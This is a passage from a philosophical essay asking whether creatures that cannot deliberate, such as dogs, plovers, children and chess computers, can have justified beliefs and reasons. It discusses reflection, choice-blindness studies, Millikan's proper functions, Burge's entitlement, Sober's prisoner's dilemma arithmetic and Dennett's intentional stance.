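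He is right that sensitivity to content is too easy to achieve to count as reasoning by itself. But a rule for ignoring people who have proved harmless has to take account of what the plover learns about each of them. If a built-in rule can take account of enough learning, we could describe much of human thinking as following a complicated rule of that kind. Tacit guidance makes the boundary harder to draw. Boghossian admits he has little helpful to say about what tacit guidance is, so it is unclear why a person could always have been under such guidance while a plover could not.

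Boghossian's best answer is that people can change their rules. A logician may come to think that modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q", has counterexamples, and resolve never to use it without restriction again. If she is careful, she may succeed. Nothing suggests a plover could do this, and Boghossian thinks this freedom is why we can hold people responsible for how they reason. This freedom is again an ability, and it explains responsibility better than it explains why the plover's response to the harmless walker could not be justified.

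Boghossian also gives an example that should trouble reliabilists. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but anyone who inferred the theorem directly from the axioms would not have reasoned well. A creature built to make that inference automatically would never reach a false conclusion by it, but its belief in the theorem would be no better justified than Norman's belief.

### Reflection by somebody else

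Smithies thinks he can explain what is wrong with Norman without denying that dogs and toddlers are justified. His test is whether the belief would survive reflection by an idealised counterpart who has the same evidence as the believer. Norman's counterpart would find nothing to support the belief about the President and would give it up. The dog's counterpart would find a clear memory of somebody burying a bone. Alston, whose idea Smithies is developing, denied that the concept of justification applies to dogs.

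Smithies escapes the regress because he allows a belief that nobody has reflected on to help justify another. The first belief only needs to be able to withstand reflection, and an idealised counterpart of the believer could keep reflecting indefinitely.

Smithies holds that a creature must actually be able to reflect to be responsible, but not to be justified. Kornblith remarks that when a neighbour's dog ruins his flowers, the neighbour is responsible and not the dog. Smithies explains that resentment and blame are ways of making demands, and that there is no point in making demands on a creature that cannot understand them or use them to regulate itself.

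Kornblith replies in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection* that Smithies is no longer talking about reflection. If no creature capable of reflection had ever evolved, Smithies would still have to say that some beliefs were justified, and explain this by a process that had never occurred. Kornblith says that if these beliefs have features that reflection would approve of, the features themselves make the beliefs justified. Real reflection often endorses bad beliefs, and Smithies removes this fault by stipulating that ideal reflection is rational. Kornblith likens this to ignoring gravity when studying a ball rolling down a slope. A physicist may learn something by ignoring friction, but would lose touch with the phenomenon by ignoring gravity.

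Smithies grants that his account is somewhat circular but denies that it is trivial. He assumes that the counterpart's reflections about the belief are justified, not that the belief itself is, and the claim that the two always go together is substantive. That reply is fair, but it does not explain why reflection should be the source of the standard rather than a good way of applying it, so Kornblith has the stronger argument. This does not save step 2, though, because if the features that reflection would detect are what justify a belief, the dog's evidence can justify its belief without anyone reflecting, even hypothetically.

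### Leaving a burning building

A man with an extreme fear of fire hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave and causes him to leave, but he does not seem to respond to it as a reason. Many philosophers conclude that to act for a reason, a person must take it to be one. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, thinks this requirement is too strong. People often know what they have most reason to do but still have to decide whether to do it, and sometimes decide not to.

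Kieran Setiya holds that an agent can act for a reason without responding to its justifying force. He imagines a man who runs out of a burning house in his underwear, leaving his family inside. When challenged, the man agrees that the danger does not justify his running away, but says that it is still his reason for running. Silverstein thinks Setiya's view fails to explain why every creature that can act for reasons is, as far as we know, also one that we can sensibly criticise for acting for bad ones. This would be a strange coincidence if the two capacities were separate.

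Silverstein prefers a middle view that he finds in David Velleman's work. A person can have an attitude about Superman by thinking of Clark Kent, even if she does not know that they are the same man. Similarly, someone might respond to the force of a reason without thinking of it as a reason. Velleman proposes that people do this when they see how a consideration would make sense of their action. Silverstein points out that this works only if making sense of an action and justifying it are the same property. Philosophers such as Parfit and Scanlon cannot accept this, because they think that what it is to count in favour of an act cannot be stated in non-normative terms.

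If the middle view is right, a creature could respond to reasons as reasons without having the concept of a reason. How many creatures do so depends on which property justifies an action. The dog probably cannot detect the property if it consists in making sense of one's own action. But if the property is simpler, such as serving the creature's goals, the dog may respond to it whenever it picks the shorter route to the bone.

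### Stockings, faces and line-ups

Kornblith also argues from psychology that people are poor judges of why they believe what they do. He relies partly on experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) recounts one in which people judged the quality of stockings arranged in a row. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left. When the researchers asked why, the participants mentioned the knit, weave and workmanship, but not the position. According to Smithies, the stockings were identical.

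In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) lamented that the famous *Telling More Than We Can Know* had not led to a continuing programme of research, and offered their work on choice blindness as a remedy. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. According to NEJM Clinician, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. On six trials, the experimenter showed them a photograph straight after they chose and asked them to explain their choice. Three of these photographs showed the face they had rejected, which the experimenter had swapped in with a conjuring trick.

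According to the University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence*, participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at once and voiced suspicion about roughly another 10 per cent later. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. These explanations were no less emotional, detailed or confident than those for real choices, according to a British Psychological Society summary. Johansson told the society that follow-up interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were merely afraid to say that something odd was going on.

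Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the setting. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, reports an experiment in which pedestrians picked someone out of a line-up and then had to explain their decision as if they had picked a different person. At the time, 68.3 per cent did not report the switch, and 39.8 per cent still did not report it in a questionnaire at the end. Those who had identified the right person were more likely to report the switch afterwards.

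In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues report three experiments in which people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed incompetent. Perhaps participants trust a competent experimenter more than their own memory, or perhaps some notice the switch but speak up only when a mistake seems likely. If the second explanation is right, the usual figures overstate how often people miss the switch.

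### Are these people stating their reasons?

Leite holds that when Anna sincerely says she believes the suspect innocent because of the witness, she is ordinarily making a commitment rather than reporting a cause. Suppose a man in the face experiment chose a woman without earrings, is handed the card of a woman with earrings, and says he chose her for her earrings. As a report of what caused his choice, this is false. But the experimenter asked him about the past, and Leite allows that someone trying to recall an earlier chain of inference is reporting and may be wrong. If the experimenter instead asked why he likes the face in front of him, he could commit himself to the earrings as his reason, and they might become his reason for liking it from then on.

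There is some evidence that mistakes of this kind can shape later attitudes. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) led participants to reject outcomes they had wanted because they had reached them through an incorrect action. Participants rejected these outcomes very confidently, and doing so changed their later preferences. This fits the idea that taking a stand has consequences, though participants took a stand by rejecting an outcome and not by stating reasons.

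The stockings example is more awkward for Leite, who requires a person's endorsement of a reason to help explain what she believes. If a shopper thinks a pair is the best because of its position, then the weave is not her reason, even if she sincerely cites it. Neither she nor anyone listening to her can tell this by thinking about the weave. Leite can say that her belief is unjustified anyway, because the pairs did not differ. But suppose that one pair had been better made, and that she had still chosen it because of its position. She would then have given a good defence of a belief that she did not hold for that reason.

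If this happens often, people have much less authority over their reasons than Leite supposes, and rationalisation is not the special case he takes it to be. Fewer people would then have justification than he thought, though he could still be right about what justification is. It is unclear how often it happens. Few people have carefully thought-out reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another after two seconds, or for choosing one of several identical stockings, so the participants in these experiments may have had little to report. The line-up study is more worrying, because identifying someone is a question of fact on which people can have real evidence. Under similar conditions, Anna's witness could confidently explain why he picked out a man he had not picked.

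### Arguing with oneself and with others

Kornblith concludes that reflection is often little more than self-congratulation. Ambardekar replies that it can improve a person's beliefs even if she is wrong about where they came from. A detective believes that the butler committed a murder, and would invent a flattering explanation if he asked himself why he believed it. Instead he asks whether the butler did it, rechecks the evidence and discovers that the businessman planted some of it to frame him. The detective never finds out what his original belief was based on, but he has corrected it. Anna does something similar when she considers whether the witness had anything to gain, rather than examining her own mind.

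The detective could still go wrong by reading the evidence to suit himself. Ambardekar grants, for the sake of argument, that solitary reflection usually fails in this way. Smithies is more optimistic and cites a 1962 study in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to state a reason for each move. But Ambardekar mainly argues that people also reflect together, while Kornblith's evidence is about people reflecting alone.

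People are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues presented participants' own arguments to them as if somebody else had made them. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

Groups can therefore solve problems that individuals get wrong. In one familiar puzzle, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Most people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes. Ambardekar cites a report that 83 per cent of people working alone get at least one of three such puzzles wrong, but that nobody does in groups of three or more. Usually at least one member sees the answer and convinces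 the others.

Such puzzles have answers that everyone can recognise once somebody explains them. Politics and religion are different, and contrary arguments sometimes leave people more entrenched. Ambardekar thinks that groups cope better if their members differ moderately, and he does not claim to have shown that reflecting with others is reliable overall. His argument gives Anna a good reason to welcome her colleague's question, since the colleague is more likely than she is to spot a weakness in the testimony. But he values the exchange of reasons as a way to reach the truth, and a reliabilist can accept that. His argument gives no reason to think that a creature outside the exchange is unjustified when it reaches the truth by some other reliable method.

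### Children who stop trusting a speaker

Young children start to respond sensibly to evidence before they can say much about it. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, distinguish two ways in which evidence can count against a belief. A child who thinks a toy is in the red box may look inside, find the box empty and conclude that the toy is not there. Epistemologists call this overriding evidence because it supports the opposite belief. Undermining evidence shows that something was wrong with the grounds for the belief. If a stranger gives you directions to the post office and a traffic warden then says that the stranger is a pathological liar, you should stop relying on the directions, even though you have not learned where the post office is.

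In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann rejects the kind of argument that undermining evidence seems to offer for the deliberation requirement. Responding properly to such evidence apparently requires thinking about one's earlier evidence and judging it to be poor. But Hofmann thinks that people begin by responding to reasons without reflection and later come to do so reflectively.

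Melis and Blakey review experiments that show how late children learn to give reasons. In a 2012 study by Michael Rohwer and colleagues, children under five correctly justified their claims to know something only 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for children aged five to seven. In a 2021 study by Blakey and colleagues, about half of the five-year-olds and more than 90 per cent of the eight-year-olds gave a relevant explanation of how they had chosen the information they needed, but only about 15 per cent of the five-year-olds gave a correct one.

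Children respond to unreliable people earlier than this. Melissa Koenig and colleagues (2004) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults naming familiar objects. One adult named them correctly, and the other made mistakes such as calling a shoe a ball. The adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. The children who had correctly said which adult was right and which was wrong accepted the reliable adult's name in 67 per cent of the trials.

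Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2013) gave children aged three to five a choice between one marshmallow immediately and two if they waited. Beforehand, an experimenter had promised each child something attractive, such as new crayons, and then either brought it or didn't. Children who had seen the experimenter keep the promise waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited three. A child who gives up may therefore be drawing a sensible conclusion about the experimenter rather than merely lacking self-control.

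Melis and Blakey acknowledge that the children may simply have formed a bad association with the unreliable adult. But they also explain how a child could go beyond such an association without already being able to think about thoughts. She believes what a man tells her, finds out several times that he was wrong, and notices that the mistakes all came from him. She then generalises, much as she might conclude that dogs bark, and treats the next thing he says as doubtful. She has begun to assess evidence, although she could not yet explain what evidence is.

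A critic might object that thinking of a source as unreliable requires the concept of belief, since an unreliable source is one that leads people to false beliefs. Melis and Blakey reply that children acquire concepts gradually. A child can pick out glasses on a table before she understands how they differ from cups, and she can likewise group the things an unreliable man has said before she knows what evidence is for. This is plausible, but the experiments do not yet show that children learn to reflect this way.

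Leite could accept this account and still say that the child gains a new status when she can vouch for what she believes. He would find it harder to maintain that her beliefs before then are merely effects of what happens to her. Hofmann describes Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan's proposal that a creature believes something for a good reason if its belief depends on a competence to revise that belief when the reason stops being good. A four-year-old who no longer takes a man's word for what things are called may already have this competence, and so may a dog that stops running for a ball after someone has faked several throws.

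## Standards that come from function and natural selection

A dog that stops chasing faked throws seems to have corrected a mistake. Reliabilists can say that the dog's eyesight and memory usually produce true beliefs, but reliabilism does not explain why they ought to. One answer is that eyesight and memory have functions, because natural selection favoured animals in which they performed those functions well. If this is right, step 1 of the argument is false. Step 1 equates normative evaluation with asking whether something is justified, but an eye can perform its function badly and nobody would call it unjustified.

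### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but it isn't what the heart is for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explained the difference by history in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, where she introduced the term "proper function". Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, restates the idea. Roughly, an effect is a proper function of a thing if three conditions hold:

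1. The thing is a copy of earlier things, as a heart is a copy, by way of the genes, of ancestral hearts.
2. The earlier things had this effect, and it helps to explain why the copying went on.
3. The earlier things won out over rivals because they had this effect and the rivals lacked it.

Without the third condition, every stage of a repeating cycle would have a proper function, since each stage helps cause its own recurrence. Hearts meet all three conditions. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, but the noise hearts make made no such difference. *Rethinking Biological Functions* makes the same point about the pressure waves a beating heart generates.

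A thing's proper function depends on its ancestors, so it can have a function it cannot perform. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling its owner to hear. A thing can also fail without being defective, as healthy lungs do under water. In her 1989 paper *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan argues that definitions of function that leave out history cannot adequately account for things that cannot perform their functions.

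Robert Cummins's definition of function provides no standard that a part could fail to meet. He defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that an investigator wants to explain. On this definition, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that drifts off without raining has not malfunctioned. Millikan points out that a washing machine can both clean clothes and rattle the dishes in a cupboard, and that nothing in the machine determines which of these an investigator should explain. She still thinks Cummins's notion is useful for explaining how things work.

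New items pose a difficulty for theories that base functions on selection, because selection cannot have favoured anything that has never existed before. No ancestor of the dog remembered a bone under this particular oak. Millikan replies that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produces it. If the dog's capacity for memory has the function of producing states that match where things are, then this particular memory has the function of matching where the bone is. Artefacts such as thermostats derive their functions from human purposes. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that critics have commonly misunderstood this part of Millikan's theory, and that every theory basing functions on selection needs it.

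### The frog and the pellet

Millikan uses functions to explain how a creature without language can represent something falsely. When a small dark object moves past a frog, the frog's eye sends a signal and the frog snaps. Lead pellets trigger the signal as dependably as flies do, so we cannot identify the error from the signal's causes. Millikan looks instead at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. Such signals helped ancestral frogs survive only when snapping put food in their stomachs. The signal can therefore do its job in the way that explains why frogs have it only if food is there. When a pellet triggers the signal, no food is there, so the signal misrepresents the situation.

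Other philosophers who start from biological function disagree about what the signal represents. Nearly every small dark moving object near an ancestral frog was edible, so snapping at small dark objects would have produced as many offspring as snapping at food. If the signal represents only a small dark object, it is accurate when a pellet goes by, and the frog is unlucky. Even so, the signal would be wrong if a damaged eye sent it when nothing was moving. The disagreement is about which standard applies to the signal. Malcolm's dog raises a similar difficulty, because it barks up a tree but we cannot say exactly how it thinks of the tree. These uncertainties do not imply that nothing could count as an error in either case.

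### Norms that an animal cannot grasp

Tyler Burge also thinks that animals fall under standards they could never formulate, but he denies that natural selection sets all of them. He put forward this view in "Perceptual Entitlement" (2003) and developed it in "Entitlement" (2020). "Entitlement" defines a norm as a standard for success in fulfilling a function, purpose or goal, or for contributing to that success. For Burge, perceptions have the function of being accurate and beliefs have the function of being true, so an inaccurate perception fails as a perception whatever else it achieves.

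He argues that these are not biological functions. A false belief necessarily fails in some respect, but not necessarily in any practical respect, because a false belief can be useful and a true one harmful. All biological functions are practical, since they contribute to surviving long enough to reproduce. So the function at which every false belief fails is not a biological one.

Suppose a bird mistakes a kite for a hawk, flies off, and escapes a cat it had not noticed. Its perception was inaccurate but useful. Burge's argument works against the view that a perception succeeds whenever it helps the animal. It is less effective against Millikan, who can say that the perception failed by a biological standard because it helped the bird by accident and not in the way that explains why birds recognise hawks. The deliberation requirement faces a problem whichever of them is right, because neither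 the accuracy of the bird's perception nor the function of its alarm system depends on whether the bird can consider reasons.

Burge's standards go beyond truth, because he thinks a belief also has the function of having some support. He calls support "warrant" when it is good enough to make the belief worth believing. He divides warrant into justification, which comes through reason, and entitlement, which does not. Beliefs formed directly from perception mainly have entitlement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, one of the main motives for theories of entitlement is that they can credit small children and animals with warrant and basic knowledge.

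A warranted belief may be false. Burge uses the term "brute error" for a mistake that a well-functioning system makes because its situation happens to mislead it. The dog makes a brute error if somebody moved the bone overnight. If it digs under the wrong tree because its memory is failing, the mistake comes from a fault in how it formed its belief. We can therefore distinguish better and worse ways for the dog to be wrong without asking it to defend its belief.

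Burge thinks that richer capacities bring further norms, including norms of deliberation. If a doctor can deliberate but doesn't, and deliberating would affect whether her diagnosis is warranted, her belief is deficient. The dog can't deliberate, so no such norm applies to it. Burge could accept something close to step 2, since justification in his sense requires reasons. He also accepts a version of step 5, because he thinks beliefs are by nature open to evaluation as true or false and as supported or unsupported. He avoids the conclusion that the dog has no beliefs by rejecting step 1.

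Burge (2009) extends this approach to action in *Primitive agency and natural norms*. He looks for a kind of agency that belongs to whole organisms rather than their parts and does not depend on thought. Eating, for example, is something an animal does, whereas digestion happens inside it. A cat that pounces too early has done badly by a standard for pouncing, though the cat has no idea of a standard. The standard applies even if nobody set it or cares about it.

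### Is a malfunction a mistake?

Defenders of the deliberation requirement may object that standards based on function miss the point. When a heart stops, something has gone wrong, but the heart has made no mistake, and it would be absurd to criticise it. Leite said that evaluating people by causes they do not settle would be no fairer than judging them by their heart rate, and the fact that hearts have functions would be unlikely to change his view.

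Millikan concedes that proper functions are normative but not evaluative, because by a norm she means any measure from which things can depart. One of her examples is that, with that kind of sky in the west, it ought to be sunny tomorrow. If it rains, nobody thinks that the weather has done anything wrong. Millikan does distinguish this "ought" from the one in "a heart ought to pump", since proper functions are neither averages nor regularities, and failing to perform one means failing to fulfil a purpose. Without that distinction, functions would give us little more than a way to describe departures from a pattern.

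Something can have a purpose without anyone having a reason to want that purpose fulfilled. The proteins on the surface of a virus have the proper function of getting it into human cells, but a doctor who blocks them has no reason to regret it. In Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), David Papineau argues that norms of judgement derive from moral or personal values, especially the value that people place on truth. On this view, biology may explain what makes a belief false, but its falsity is bad only if someone values truth.

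Papineau's view is a good reason to deny that functions determine what anyone should do. But we can judge something against a standard without endorsing the standard. A vet can say that a dog sees badly without blaming the dog or supposing that it has a duty to see better. She is also not merely reporting that its eyes are unusual, since they would still be bad if an epidemic had damaged every dog's eyes in the same way. Criticizing someone, in the sense of demanding that she give her reasons or change her mind, is only one kind of evaluation. It requires a creature that can understand the demand, as Smithies said of blame.

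The objection is also right that hearts and dogs fail in different ways. The dog that digs under the wrong tree has made a mistake even if every part of it works properly, whereas a heart that stops has not, because it does not represent anything. Hurley's conditions for saying that an animal's reasons are its own include the possibility of mistake and some degree of connection among its reasons. The dog plausibly meets the first condition when it finds no bone and looks elsewhere. A frog that swallows one pellet after another is a much weaker candidate, although its signals can be false.

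A defender of the argument can still save step 1 by using "normative" only for evaluation that involves criticism. She would then need a stronger version of step 5, which the function of belief does not support.

### Goals in cactuses, plankton and rats

Biologists often go beyond functions and describe organisms as if they were pursuing goals. They may say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking" in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Such descriptions might seem to show that there is agency wherever there is adaptation.

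According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha distinguishes biologists' habit of treating evolved organisms as agents from their habit of treating selection itself as one. He thinks the first is often well founded and the second often causes confusion. Treating an organism as an agent still requires it to have "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from producing pollen, which helps those genes spread. Okasha says we can regard this sterility as a goal of the genes but not of the plant.

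Wilson finds this condition too tidy. He argues that one could equally well say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, and that human beings are agents despite a great deal of disunity. Diane was an agent when she scratched a car out of a resentment that her own conclusions ruled out. Wilson is right about people, but his reply also shows how little evidence such descriptions require. If we can say that a plant has "decided on the whole to put up with" sterility, as Wilson suggests, then the fact that such a description fits is almost no evidence that the plant decides anything.

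Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives further reasons for caution. The processes people call goal-directed, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog, a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched, and the control of body temperature, work in quite different ways. We may group them together only because we are prone to see purposes everywhere. If they share something real, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about.

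A function is also not the same thing as a goal. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what they are trying to achieve. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day in response to light. One might say that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, but selection probably favoured the behaviour for another reason, such as avoiding predators. So even when a creature does have a goal, we cannot discover it simply by finding out what its behaviour evolved to do.

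Appearances can mislead in the same way. A hunting *Portia* spider seems to survey the ground before taking a detour during which it loses sight of its prey. Experiments suggest that it follows a simple rule rather than a plan. The rule tells it which way to move based on the horizontal lines in its field of vision, and happens to produce the most direct route.

Other experiments suggest that some animals have real goals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then tested whether they kept pressing once the reward had lost its value for them. A rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit, while one that stops is sensitive to whether it still wants the outcome. Before crediting a rat with a goal, Dickinson also requires it to adjust when a different action starts to produce the food, and he argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second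 criterion is too strict. Both criteria concern how the animal controls its behaviour now, which we can't determine from its evolutionary history.

The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) thinks Okasha has concentrated on the wrong question. He says that usefulness ultimately justifies a scientific concept, and that Okasha should have looked at how well thinking of organisms as agents helps biologists form testable hypotheses. That may be a good defence of the practice, but someone who credited *Portia* with a plan might predict its route correctly and still be wrong about how it found the way.

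### Cooperation without a chooser

Elliott Sober's "Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution" (1998) argues that natural selection can favour traits that a rational agent would not choose. This weakens one reason for regarding selection as a kind of deliberation carried out over generations. Sober examines what he calls the heuristic of personification, in which a biologist predicts which trait will evolve by asking which of the available traits an organism would choose if it could choose rationally and wanted to maximise its fitness.

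His first counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma. Sober points out in *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2008 online edition) that it is the usual starting point for asking when self-interest favours cooperation, both in rational choice and in evolution. Two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one player's payoff, which for animals we can take to be a number of offspring.

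| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does. The player gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Someone who reasons by dominance, choosing the option that is better in every case, will therefore defect. If both players defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view that the puzzle shows a conflict between what is rational for individuals and for a group.

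Suppose that half of a population inherits a tendency always to cooperate and the other half a tendency always to defect. If the animals meet at random, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors average 3, so defection spreads. Now suppose that animals tend to meet their own type. With an assortment of 0.6, an animal is paired with its own type 60 per cent of the time and with a random member of the population the other 40 per cent.

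- A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Its average payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.
- A defector meets a cooperator with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Its average payoff is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

If these payoffs are numbers of offspring, cooperators make up about 57 per cent of the next generation. At this level of assortment, they keep their advantage however common they become. When the population is evenly split, cooperators do better than defectors only if assortment is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

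The arithmetic depends only on who meets whom, so the similar individuals who meet need not be relatives. Skyrms (2002) quotes the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who observed that altruists may settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because a gene for altruism also affects where they prefer to live.

Selection thus favours the behaviour that a chooser reasoning by dominance avoids. Such a chooser considers switching to defection while keeping the same partner, which would raise a single cooperator's expected payoff from 2.4 to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Selection instead depends on how cooperators do on average compared with defectors, who mostly have worse partners.

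Sober acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the dominance principle, which some theories of rational choice reject. An evidential decision theorist values each option by what she should expect to happen given that she takes it. Suppose she thinks her partner is probably like her, and puts the chance that the partner cooperates at 0.8 if she cooperates and 0.2 if she defects. She then values cooperating at 2.4 and defecting at 1.8, so she cooperates. A critic will say that her choice cannot change what her partner does and that she is giving up a point or two. If the evidential theorist is right about rational choice, this case does not show a difference between selection and deliberation.

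Sober also compares deliberation with natural selection when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose they know they will play exactly ten rounds. Defecting is best in the tenth round, because nothing comes after it. Neither player then has anything to lose by defecting in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Now imagine a population in which half the animals always defect and half play "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Even with random meetings, tit for tat averages 19.5 over the ten rounds, and constant defection averages 12. Selection then favours tit for tat, because it can act only on behaviours that are present, whereas a deliberating player can consider options nobody has tried. One such option is to play tit for tat but always defect in the last round. A mutant that did this would score 32 against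 a tit-for-tat player, who would score only 30 against its own kind, and cooperation could start to break down from the last round backwards.

According to Wilson, Okasha discusses six areas in which adaptation and rationality may diverge, including trust, fairness and choices between present and future rewards, and replies to the argument in each. Bacteria would also cooperate given the right payoffs and enough assortment, so even if evolved behaviour always matched what the best theory of rational choice recommends, this would not show that any agent had followed the theory.

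### Reasons that nobody has thought of

Daniel Dennett thinks that there can be reasons nobody represents, which he calls "free-floating rationales". Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* describes how, on Dennett's account, these reasons arise once things reproduce and sustain their lineages. Some patterns then persist because of the part they play in that process, and we can explain them by their purpose as well as by their causes. Organisms therefore have reasons for what they do, even though they cannot give those reasons to themselves or anyone else.

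Dennett discusses a broken-wing display like that of Kornblith's plover, which works because predators prefer prey that looks easy to catch. He asks who recognised this rationale, if the bird and its ancestors did not, and answers that Mother Nature did, by which he means nobody. He still thinks selection can respond to reasons, and that it differs from human engineers only in degree. Engineers, he points out, sometimes adopt the first design that occurs to them, and some are much more alert than others to the considerations for and against a design.

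Critics reply that the rationale is redundant. Suppose we know that birds with the display lost fewer chicks, and that their offspring inherited it. Adding that there was a reason for the display does not seem to help us predict more. Dennett could answer that it lets us see what displays that evolved separately in different species have in common. But we can already express that by saying "they evolved because they protected the young", where "because" is causal, as in "the bridge collapsed because of rust".

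To test whether Dennett's rationales are more than explanatory reasons, suppose that the local foxes learn that a limping bird means a nest nearby, and start to search the ground whenever they see one. The rationale still explains why the birds perform, since it concerns what happened to their ancestors. Yet nothing now counts in favour of performing, and a good deal counts against it. The explanation of a behaviour can therefore stay the same while the normative reason for it disappears. Even when the two coincide, as they did before the foxes learned, they are different facts, because the explanation concerns the past and the normative reason concerns what the display would achieve in the present.

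Whether this second fact is a normative reason for the bird depends on whether keeping its chicks alive is an end that can give it reasons. Papineau would presumably say that somebody has to value that end. Burge could say that the display succeeds or fails by a standard that applies to the bird's own action, whether or not anyone values the end. But even a consideration that does favour a behaviour need not be the creature's reason for it, just as saving the rainforest was not Lancelot's. The creature would have to be responding to that consideration. The plover learns to ignore harmless walkers, so it is at least responding to something that affects whether the display is worth making, whereas a cactus does not respond to whether any animal is still around to eat it and has spines either way.

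## Predicting a system as if it were rational

A birdwatcher who sees a fox near a plover's nest can predict that the plover will start to limp by supposing that it wants to protect its chicks and believes the fox will follow an injured bird. Daniel Dennett thinks that if suppositions like these predict a system's behaviour well enough, in enough different situations, the system has beliefs and desires, even if it has never considered a reason for anything. If he is right, step 6 of the argument, that non-deliberating systems have beliefs and desires only in a manner of speaking, is false.

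### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a chess player could try to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, she would trace the flow of electricity through the machine until it printed a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing in the machine was broken. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

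From the intentional stance, the player would predict the program's move by working out the best move for an opponent that knew the rules, could see the board and wanted to win. This is risky, because a badly designed program may not find the best move. But Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the player can rule out most of the others even when she cannot tell which move is most likely.

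The choice between stances is practical. A person might take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, since she would keep losing if she refused to treat it as rational. The same person might take the design stance when she rewrites its program and the physical stance when she repairs it.

People often take the intentional stance towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, everyone knows it will go towards the cheese. Dennett argues that even behaviourists, who wanted to predict bodily movements without mentioning beliefs or desires, tacitly relied on this stance. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air. We expect it to take a fifth step instead,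 because we assume that it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it.

### Is belief too cheap?

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one could predict the chess computer by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really had them. Ten years later he claimed that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

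On his account, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent. She credits it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The beliefs are mostly truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. The desires are for things such as food, comfort and survival, and for whatever it believes will help to secure them. She then predicts that it will do what those beliefs and desires make it rational to do. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mainly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool may do so because he correctly believes that he is sitting a yard from the stool and that he seems to see a snake on it.

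One objection is that almost anything would count as a believer. Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict, correctly, that it will not move. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up a belief and a desire to fit, so the strategy did not help us predict anything we couldn't predict before.

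This reply seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer may find a thermostat as easy to predict as we find the lectern. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would find people as easy to predict as an engineer finds a thermostat. It would be odd to conclude that we have beliefs from our point of view but not from theirs.

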